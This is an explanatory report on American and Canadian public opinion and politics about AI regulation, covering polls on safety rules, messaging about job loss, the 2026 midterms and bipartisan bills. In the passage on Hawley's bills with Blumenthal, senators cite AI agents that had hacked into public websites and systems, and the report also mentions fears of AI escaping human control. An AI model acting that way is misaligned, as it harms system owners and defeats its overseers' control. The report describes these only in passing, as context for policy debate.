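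Between 77% and 84% of people found the arguments for regulating AI that makes important decisions convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for the arguments against, such as that too much caution would hurt innovation. Even on the lowest figures, at least 36% must have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end, 79% supported a government test before companies use such systems, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The test would check for bias, breaches of regulations and security weaknesses, so it only partly overlaps with testing advanced AI for catastrophic risks.

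The objections quoted for these proposals concern innovation and speed, not China. The program came closer to testing the race frame when it asked about a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire without human control. One argument against the treaty was that limits on the United States and its allies could give their enemies an advantage. Support for the treaty fell from 81% in March 2024 to 74%, the largest drop among the six policies. The race frame may be becoming more persuasive on military AI, though other events in those 17 months could also explain the drop.

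*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted and published by the polling company Change Research. Asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if that meant potentially losing the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured stricter rules than opposed them. The company had found a similar majority in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

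The wording probably raises support for the rules, because it presents the benefit as definite and the loss of the lead as only possible. "Stricter rules" could also appeal to people who mainly want protection from layoffs, despite the word "safety" in the headline. Americans were split in the September Politico poll, but it asked about slowing AI down, a bigger sacrifice than accepting stricter rules.

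The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's own June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, who had to choose between two policies at a time.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 66% | 21% |
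| Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Local data center with AI safeguards | No local data center | 47% | 38% |
| No local data center | Local data center with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |

The descriptions in the first row favour the first option. Mandatory standards were described as stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons and stopping AI from escaping human control, while the alternative was described as leaving users responsible for any illegal activity. Support for a guaranteed "off switch" was even higher, at 86%, but respondents were asked only whether they agreed and saw no argument against it.

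Support for a local ban on data centers was 19 points lower when the other option included safeguards. Those safeguards combined safety requirements with worker retraining, so it's unclear from this question whether people accepted the data center because of safer AI, help for workers or both.

Fewer voters object to the race frame when a survey doesn't force a choice. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, Toscano and Stone found that only 21% of voters disagreed with David Sacks's call to help AI companies win, while about 44% took neither side. Many people may not object to winning the race until they hear about its possible downsides.

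Concern about China can also raise support for some safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%) and export controls on AI (72% to 61%). With roughly 340 people in each party, the margin of error for these gaps is about 10 points, so the 9-point gap on testing could be due to chance. In the focus groups, Engagious found that some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A politician who uses the race frame to oppose testing may therefore be addressing people who think testing helps the US win.

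### What can be inferred from people who want both?

Many people want both protection for workers and control over advanced AI. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 adults gave each goal high priority, so at least about 6 in 10 must have given high priority to both. A politician can therefore propose both to the same supporters.

This overlap doesn't show that worry about jobs produces support for safety rules. Distrust of technology companies could cause both, and so could knowing more about AI. Some people also rate every worthy goal as important. If any of these explains the overlap, a warning about layoffs could make people more worried about jobs without changing their views on testing.

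Even if worry about jobs did cause support for testing, a warning might have little effect. Suppose 80 in every 100 people worry about AI and jobs, and 80% of them support mandatory testing, compared with 50% of the others. Overall support is then 74%. If a warning raises the number of worried people to 90, and worry explains the whole 30-point difference, support rises to 77%. The gain is only 3 points because most people were already worried. If distrust of technology companies explains the whole difference instead, the warning doesn't raise support at all.

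Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. A typical survey of 1,000 people, split in half, would detect it about one time in five.

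## Do messages about AI job loss win votes?

Promising to protect workers from AI wins less support than promising to protect them from offshoring (companies moving jobs abroad), although it does appeal to workers who feel threatened by technology. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) found this in a survey experiment in ten countries, reported in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*. Each person read one of nine excerpts from candidates' speeches, chosen at random. Each excerpt promised to protect workers from one of three threats: offshoring, automation and AI, or changes in what consumers buy. The promise appeared alone, with populist rhetoric (which sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite), or with both populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric (which defines the nation by ethnicity).

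Support was lower overall when the threat to jobs was technology than when it was offshoring or changing demand. Among workers who felt vulnerable to technology, the mainstream, left-wing populist and nationalist styles all worked, so no type of candidate has an obvious advantage in competing for these workers.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, measured a similar gap in the United States. They asked about 3,500 adults to imagine a local company laying off 1,000 employees because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt. People rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs. Demand for action was 14 percentage points higher for offshoring and 9 points higher for automation than for bankruptcy. Because people answered on a scale,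 these figures probably mean 1.4 and 0.9 points out of 10, not shares of people who changed their minds.

So voters see layoffs caused by machines as a political matter, but less so than layoffs caused by offshoring. Baccini and colleagues suggest this is partly because offshoring benefits foreign workers, a group voters can identify and resent. They also cite research suggesting that people in rich countries may see new technology as a national strength. A nationalist who supports tariffs may therefore hesitate to restrict American AI, especially after hearing about the race with China.

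The gap may have narrowed since the American survey ended in January 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley now give voters someone to blame, namely AI companies and their owners.

### Does the warning help Democrats or Republicans?

Heinrich and Witko (2022), in *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences*, found little sign that worry about automation helps Democrats, despite the party's reputation for supporting workers. They told some Americans how likely technology was to take their job, then asked them to choose between invented candidates with different priorities, with and without party labels. Learning about the risk didn't make people favour candidates with particular priorities. It did make Republicans, and independents whose jobs were at low risk, slightly more supportive of Republican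 candidates. The Institute for the Future of Work notes in its summary of the study that the Democrats' reputation won them little support among the workers most exposed to automation.

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted Republican, while those who thought AI helps workers were more likely to have voted Democratic. In Canada, people who expected replacement leaned towards the left-wing New Democratic Party instead. American Democrats who warn about job loss are thus partly addressing people who usually vote against them. Winning those voters could help Democrats a lot, but persuading them may be hard.

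### Blue Rose's polls and video tests

The most optimistic evidence for Democrats comes from Blue Rose Research, a firm that works to help them win. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (March 2026) combines polls from online panels with tests of political videos.

AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Still, in a March survey of 6,594 people, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. When leaders in government and the technology industry say that AI won't cause widespread job losses, 67% distrust the statement and 26% trust it.

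Blue Rose Research also asked people to choose between policies.

| Choice offered | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help for people who lose jobs to AI** | | | | |
| Government creates good-paying jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Government gives people money directly | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Neither | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| **Government's priority on AI** | | | | |
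| Help workers, even if it limits tech profits | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Help tech companies compete, even if US jobs go | 20% | 15% | 23% | 24% |

Trump's voters prefer jobs over cash about as strongly as Harris's voters do. This preference may help explain why warnings about job loss do so little to increase support for redistribution.

Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style clips from January 2025 to March 2026, measuring how much each one increased support for Democrats. Populist messages about AI did best of the topics compared. The firm's example script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years while "mega-corporations" keep the profits. It then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

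These tests measure a video's immediate effect on survey participants, not the effect of a campaign. The comparison between topics is also limited because the videos differed in much more than their topic. The AI videos may have had better presenters or more generous promises than the videos about immigration or health care. For example, voters who liked the example script may have liked its promise of free health care rather than its message about AI.

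Populist rhetoric doesn't always help a candidate. In a British experiment with about 9,000 people, a team including Kollberg randomly varied whether fictional candidates made populist arguments on a range of issues. On average, these arguments lowered people's opinion of the candidate. The British study varied only the rhetoric, whereas the American script also promised large benefits, which may explain much of its appeal. American voters may also like populism more than British voters do.

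### Which findings survive the criticism?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for faster adoption of technology, attacked Blue Rose's report in *Polling as Propaganda*, calling it a Democratic messaging document whose purpose appears on its final slide. Both organisations have a stake in the argument, since Blue Rose wants to find messages that elect Democrats and ITIF wants to discredit a message that could lead to restrictions on technology.

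ITIF's strongest criticism is of the script's claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs". The script cites no source, and ITIF says no mainstream projection comes close. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so the claim implies losing about 120 million in five years. Even Sanders's staff estimated a smaller loss, over ten years. The test therefore can't show whether a more defensible forecast would persuade as many people.

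ITIF is also right that some questions force an unfair choice. People had to choose whether the government should prioritize helping workers at some cost to tech profits or helping tech companies while those companies eliminated American jobs, with no option for growth that benefits both. The 58% to 20% result therefore exaggerates support for limiting profits. Its direction is more believable than its size, because when AP-NORC asked neutrally about separate goals, more people also gave high priority to protecting workers than to promoting innovation.

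Blue Rose Research writes that voters see prices and AI as "one unified threat", but it asked about the two worries separately, and none of its published questions tests whether people connect them.

Other parts of ITIF's criticism are weaker. ITIF says the firm primed people with the idea of a rigged economy and then treated the 64% who agreed as confirmation. But the phrases it objects to come from the report's introduction, which is commentary for readers. The question itself offered a reasonable alternative, that things are mostly fair and people who work hard can get ahead.

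ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. But Blue Rose presented that result alongside the more alarming ones. ITIF doesn't mention that when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic.

ITIF missed a problem in the questions about personal risk. In the Blue Rose survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing a job for any reason includes losing one to AI. Mentioning AI seems to raise concern by itself, so these percentages are a poor measure of how many people feel at risk.

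AI's 29th-place ranking is credible because a firm selling messages about AI has no reason to understate the issue, and the September poll for Alex Bores's organisation also ranked AI last among 13 issues. The preference for jobs over direct payments is credible too. The phrase "good-paying jobs" makes that option sound attractive, but a 37-point gap is too large for the wording alone to explain, and people could also answer "neither" or "not sure". The claim that populist messages about AI help Democrats most is plausible but needs a test with accurate scripts that differ only in topic.

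### Trump voters and candidates who would regulate AI

Conservative opponents of the AI industry have their own evidence that voters will reward them. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for a January 2026 report by Toscano and Stone. The survey included a national sample and extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan.

The survey included an experiment about candidates for Congress. Each respondent heard that a Republican or Democratic candidate in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI (called preemption), or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

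Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Reactions to preemption depended on the state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Trump voters strongly opposed Republican candidates who supported it. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral, and those in the most Democratic states preferred Republican candidates who supported preemption.

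The differences between groups of states are uncertain. Six combinations of party and position, three groups of states and two main groups of voters make 36 cells. If respondents were spread evenly, each cell would contain about 170 people, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The cells for Democratic states were probably smaller, because the institute concentrated its interviews elsewhere.

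Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking people's reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". The Institute for Family Studies' summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, omits that caution and states that these voters will oppose such candidates at the ballot box. A Trump voter who dislikes preemption may still vote for the Republican when the only alternative is a Democrat. The issue is more likely to matter in Republican primaries, where voters can choose another Republican.

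The experiment also leaves out jobs. Few people would object to protecting children, so the popularity of that position doesn't show how well a candidate would do by promising to limit layoffs. The nearest evidence is that 76% of voters supported making employers report layoffs caused by AI, but the researchers didn't present this policy as a candidate's position.

Jobs weren't the most popular theme when voters, not just Trump voters, read anonymous quotations about AI, either. The most popular statement was Pope Leo XIV's, that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment" and respect life, and 60% agreed with it. Hawley's statement about the working man came second. Almost as many voters disagreed (31%) as agreed with Marc Andreessen's. The pope's statement probably beat Hawley's in large part because it asks for very little that anyone could oppose.

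### The 2026 midterm campaign

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, after heavy campaign spending by both parties' candidates and the AI industry. Much of the advertising about AI had little to do with jobs.

Late in October, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced a $4 million advertising campaign against Republican members of the House in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Curi (2026) reported in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* that the advertisements attacked the members for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The group chose this subject because its polls showed voters were more concerned about a ban on state rules than about data centers.

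Curi called the campaign a test of how far anxiety about AI would sway results, but it couldn't measure that well. The group picked four swing districts instead of choosing at random where to advertise, and the announcement came five days before the election. Four districts would have been too few even if they had been chosen at random. If the change in the vote typically differs between districts by about 3 points for unrelated reasons, the average of four districts has a margin of error of about 3 points, and an advertising campaign rarely moves a House race by that much.

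The industry's side spent far more. Terpstra (2026) reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that AI interest groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the election by September. Much of the money came through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to opposition from voters in both parties.

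In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs. Most of the races they entered were for safe seats, but nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive ones. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races, and the industries' side had lost nine. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White's longer analysis nine days later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), also found that most of the money in competitive races went to the losing side.

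Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, a group that supports regulation, quickly called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against it (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The losses of industry-backed candidates don't show that voters punished them for that support. Republicans did badly across the country, so a group that backed mostly Republicans would have done badly whatever voters thought of AI. If Republicans lost three-quarters of competitive races regardless of who paid for their advertisements, a group that backed twelve Republicans would expect nine of them to lose. The totals also combine AI with cryptocurrency. A fairer test would compare candidates who received the industry's money with similar candidates of the same party who didn't.

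The results do give politicians less reason to fear that the industry can defeat anyone who wants to regulate it, since $100 million of advertising failed to decide several close races.

### What did the exit polls show?

The economy was the leading issue in the 2026 midterm elections. In the survey behind PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called it the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Most voters were concerned about the price of petrol and groceries. In CBS News' exit polls (2026), people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats for the House, as did people whose finances had got worse over two years. Voters were also tired of Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

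Fear of AI could be part of that economic discontent. A worker who sees colleagues replaced by software may tell an interviewer that the economy is bad without mentioning AI. But voters complained most about prices, and inflation while Trump's party was in power would have hurt the party even without any message about AI.

The exit polls covered AI through a question about data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote. This share isn't directly comparable to the 4 in 10 who put the economy first, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor but could choose only one as the most important.

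Large majorities, both nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed a data center in their community. CBS News concluded that this helped Democrats, because most opponents of data centers voted for them. But most Republicans also opposed data centers, and they voted mainly for Republican candidates. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if nobody had changed their vote over the issue.

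*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credited anger about data centers with helping Democrats in key races. That may be right in places where people were fighting over a particular project. But most opposition to data centers isn't about AI replacing workers. So the midterms are much better evidence that AI can become a campaign issue than they are that warnings about job loss win elections.

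### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue before the election. AP-NORC's September poll found almost no difference in trust between them. Rasmussen Reports found a Democratic lead the same month, and the surveys that Tomorrow Together commissioned in its four districts found Democrats ahead by 7 to 10 points.

The surveys in the four districts differ too much from AP-NORC's earlier poll to support Curi's suggestion that opinion had shifted. AP-NORC asked adults across the country about handling AI in general, while the Democratic group's pollster asked people in swing districts whom they trusted to hold AI executives accountable. The second question is easier for Democrats, who are already known for criticising big business. A question about beating China in AI would probably have helped Republicans.

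Both results fit the idea that which party owns AI as an issue depends on which aspect of it people have in mind. Even when the message is about executives and laid-off workers, Democrats compete with Hawley, who criticises the same companies on behalf of the same workers.

A party with a clear lead on AI would gain few votes from it while voters care more about other issues. If AI were the deciding issue for 5% of voters, and they preferred Democrats by 10 points, the Democrats' overall margin over Republicans would grow by half a point, enough to change only the closest races. If layoffs made AI the deciding issue for 20% of voters, the same lead would add 2 points.

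## Which coalitions for AI rules could hold?

Republicans and Democrats in the US have worked together most successfully to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. They have also jointly proposed bills to measure AI layoffs and to test advanced AI, though none had become law by late November 2026. These alliances tend to break when a proposal adds taxes or benefits, or overrides state laws.

### How people can back one rule for different reasons

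In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and other job changes to the Labor Department every quarter. In a press release (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Hawley said AI was already replacing American workers and cited predictions of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. Warner said the information could help AI create opportunity instead of leaving workers behind. Hawley used a job-loss frame and Warner something closer to an opportunity frame to support the same reporting requirement.

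Legislators can vote for the same bill for different reasons. A third senator who thought fears of layoffs were exaggerated could vote to require the same reports, expecting them to prove it. An alliance like this can last as long as every member prefers the rule to no rule.

A coalition whose members support a rule for different reasons becomes fragile when the rule needs more detail, because those reasons can lead them to want different details. One senator might want to count every job that a company leaves unfilled after buying AI software, while another might count only dismissals. Opponents can also split a coalition by giving some of its members what they want. A senator who mainly cares about skills might stop pressing for layoff reports if AI companies offered to pay for retraining.

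### Who wants what?

Labour unions and the economic left want rules on employers. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argues that employers already have too much power over workers and that AI is making the harm worse. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters for the progressive group Working Families Power. In the poll, 84% supported free training for displaced workers, and 69% supported a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, the lowest support for any policy included.

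Populist conservatives such as Hawley attack the same companies, but in the name of family, faith and the nation. They also defend states' right to make their own laws. Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters want states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home.

AI safety groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation care most about catastrophic risks. AI companies disagree about regulation. Microsoft and Meta lobbied to block state laws, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for strong rules. Pro-growth centrists in both parties want some national rules and fast adoption. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, rejects the idea that the only options are doing nothing and banning AI.

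The table summarises what prominent members of each group have proposed or backed. Members of the same group often differ, and some, such as Bernie Sanders, belong to two groups.

| Response | Unions and economic left | Populist conservatives | AI safety groups | AI industry | Pro-growth centrists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Yes, and some want a pause | Yes | Yes | Split | Yes, with one national standard |
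| Deployment restrictions | Yes | Some, such as limits on driverless trucks | Rarely take a position | No | Mostly just reporting of layoffs |
| Redistribution | Yes | Little sign of support | Rarely take a position | Rarely | Some Democrats |
| Training | Yes | Rarely a priority | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Enablement | With conditions | Split over data centers | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | No | No | No | Some, especially on state laws | No |

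Worker training has the fewest opponents, which may explain why Congress keeps proposing it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026) reviewed the six bills on AI and work that members introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that they mainly sought better data and more training. But training doesn't limit how anyone builds or uses AI, so a coalition could agree on it and still disagree about every rule in this debate. Among the rules, those on safety have the widest support.

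### What happened in the states?

State legislatures began passing AI laws before Congress did much about AI. In *How new issues become polarized*, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff examined why some of these laws won votes from both parties. They surveyed state legislators, then followed legislation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings and votes.

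A survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 drew replies from 129 offices in 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all legislators.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Risks of automating labour outweigh the benefits | 30% | 18% |
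| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police using AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |

About 43 Democratic and 84 Republican legislators answered, so a gap between the parties of less than about 17 points could be due to chance. The gaps on formal regulation and policing are larger than that. Legislators mostly agreed that AI needed attention, and 65% wanted to start regulating immediately, but they disagreed about how firmly to regulate.

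#### Four things that can divide the parties

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

A 2019 Idaho law shows how the definition of a problem can affect support for regulation. It concerned software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias, and the bill required tools to be free of it. Opponents disputed that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued for transparency, so that the public could inspect how the tools work. The bill had only narrowly passed its committee, but the Republican-dominated legislature passed the new version unanimously. Because the sponsor changed both the bill and the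 argument, it is unclear whether the new argument alone won the votes.

The bill also had the support of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail payments. These companies lose business when courts use software to release people without bail. The coalition's director helped draft the law. Legislators who cared about transparency could vote with an industry that wanted to protect its income.

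In Illinois, bipartisan support for AI hiring rules varied with the type of rule. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed that companies relying only on AI to choose whom to interview in person should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement mechanism.

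The researchers suspect that the 2019 agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a light rule because it approves the use of AI and helps them resist stronger rules, while Democrats may accept it as a first step towards those rules. The Hawley–Warner bill could have the same weakness, since it only requires reporting. Once the reports come in, one sponsor may want limits on layoffs and the other more training.

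Two Colorado laws show how the participants in a debate can affect party support. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill to make insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for a bill to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and only two witnesses, both from the industry, opposed it. It passed with some Republican votes, including from legislators who had fought the insurance bill.

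The second bill covered schools as well as policing, which made it harder to treat as an ordinary dispute about crime. The researchers call this strategy "subsystem shopping", meaning campaigners attach an issue to whichever policy area gives it the best chance. But the Colorado bills also differed in that one regulated private companies and the other restricted the government, and Republicans may mind restricting the government less. Two bills are too few to separate these explanations.

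#### Why did the openings narrow?

Jacobson and colleagues argue that cooperation has become harder since 2022 because people now connect AI with issues that one party already owns, technology companies have coordinated their lobbying, and legislators have moved from light rules to stronger ones. This is plausible, but their survey and case studies end in 2022, so they didn't measure the change. They also studied only bills that passed, so they left out any that partisanship blocked.

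Their evidence suggests that it will be harder to build a coalition for rules on replacing workers than for rules on testing AI. A law against replacing staff would probably set businesses in many sectors against unions, as the insurance bill did. A testing law would mainly affect a few developers, as the facial recognition bill did, but those developers now have far more money and lobbyists than the small companies did in 2022.

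*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Republican support for regulation rose to a majority between the two surveys, though Democrats remained more supportive. Across the surveys, 72% of officials backed safety rules and 58% opposed a basic income. The parties were closer on what AI would do than on what government should do about it, which suggests that people can agree on a warning about AI without supporting the same policies.

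### Four tests in Congress

#### Blocking state laws

In 2025, Republican leaders tried to use Trump's budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority of companies such as Microsoft and Meta and had the support of Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios.

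Opposition to the federal moratorium on state AI laws was unusually broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) describes critics ranging from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell to the Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. Opponents talked mainly about child safety, privacy, consumer protection and the danger of suspending laws on a fast-changing technology, and said little about jobs.

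Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. She then withdrew her support and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, but senators were less united than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

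An alliance against a ban on state AI laws is easier to hold together than one for a new law. Blackburn and Cantwell could both defend states' power to regulate AI without agreeing on how states should use it. Toscano and Stone report that Trump ordered his advisers to propose a national framework after a second attempt to pass a ban failed in Congress.

Two later drafts were attempts to trade safety rules for limits on state laws. The Great American AI Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats released in June 2026, would have made large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, but left states free to regulate how AI is used. Its sponsors spoke of American leadership and innovation as well as safety, and the Democrat Lori Trahan said it protected workers.

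The trade satisfied few of the groups whose support it needed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed overriding the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also objected. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a stronger offer that would let the government block unsafe models but would still override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that there was almost no chance of action before the midterms.

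Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that since December 2025 EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws.

#### Hawley's bills with Democrats

Hawley has worked with different Democrats depending on the AI risk. His bill with Warner was about layoffs. As of March 2026, the American Institute of Physics tracker page *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* listed no action on the bill after its introduction. With Richard Blumenthal, he proposed a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems.

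*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran were promoting a bill to require a human-controlled "kill switch" in AI systems. But Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Bills like this one show that individual members can cooperate across parties, but not that party leaders would let the bills reach a vote.

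Even the modest layoff bill may lead to disputes over facts. GovAI questions whether companies can reliably say which layoffs AI caused. Some companies may blame AI for ordinary cuts, as Kratsios has argued, and others may avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism. If the published figures are unreliable, people who expect mass unemployment and people who doubt it can both dismiss them.

But interest in better data extends beyond labour politics. FedScoop reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns mainly on AI safety, backed a separate bill on workforce data and forecasting. In July 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks was part of another bipartisan push for data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

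#### The data center moratorium

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt AI data center construction until the country has strong safeguards. Their bill aims to protect workers, consumers, communities, privacy, civil rights and the environment. On the right, Hawley also called for a pause on new data centers after the midterms, but he addressed his call to fellow Republicans, and neither campaign has produced a law.

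A coalition against data centres can attract more people by giving many reasons to oppose them, but this also gives its opponents more ways to divide it. A company could promise to pay for its own electricity, which would satisfy people worried about their bills. Neighbours who object to noise might accept a site further away. The people worried about layoffs or dangerous AI would then have to continue alone, and they have the weakest reason to focus on data centres.

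#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also halt development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

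Sanders, the best-known American critic of AI's effect on workers, argued for this bill mostly on grounds other than job loss. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

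The bill attracted interest beyond the left but did not gain cross-party sponsorship. Sanders spoke at the same AI conference as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, but the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Republicans may have stayed away because of the bill's sponsors, since party cues can turn people against a policy. They may equally have disliked the policy itself, which is much stricter than Hawley's evaluation programme. Opponents can also argue that the bill's definition covers some existing models.

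### Politicians and voters in Canada

Politicians and voters may prefer different coalitions. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports Canadian surveys in which local politicians mostly saw AI as helping workers and favoured long-term responses, while their constituents wanted short-term protection. An alliance for training, for example, may seem sensible to legislators but offer little to a worker who expects to be laid off next year.

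Experience of automation may narrow that gap. In communities with high exposure to earlier automation, politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits. The researchers suggest that visible change could reduce political support for AI. The study compares places at one time, so it can't show that layoffs changed anyone's mind. Towns with a history of factory closures may also elect different kinds of people.

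Canada's national debate is similarly divided. Federal policy promotes AI for growth and digital independence from the United States, which matches the optimistic tone of Canadian parliamentary speeches. Perspectives Journal's *Canada is Betting on AI for National Economic Growth* criticises the plan from the labour left, arguing that commercialisation puts profit ahead of the public good. But it accepts the need for research and standards, and also supports relying less on American technology companies.

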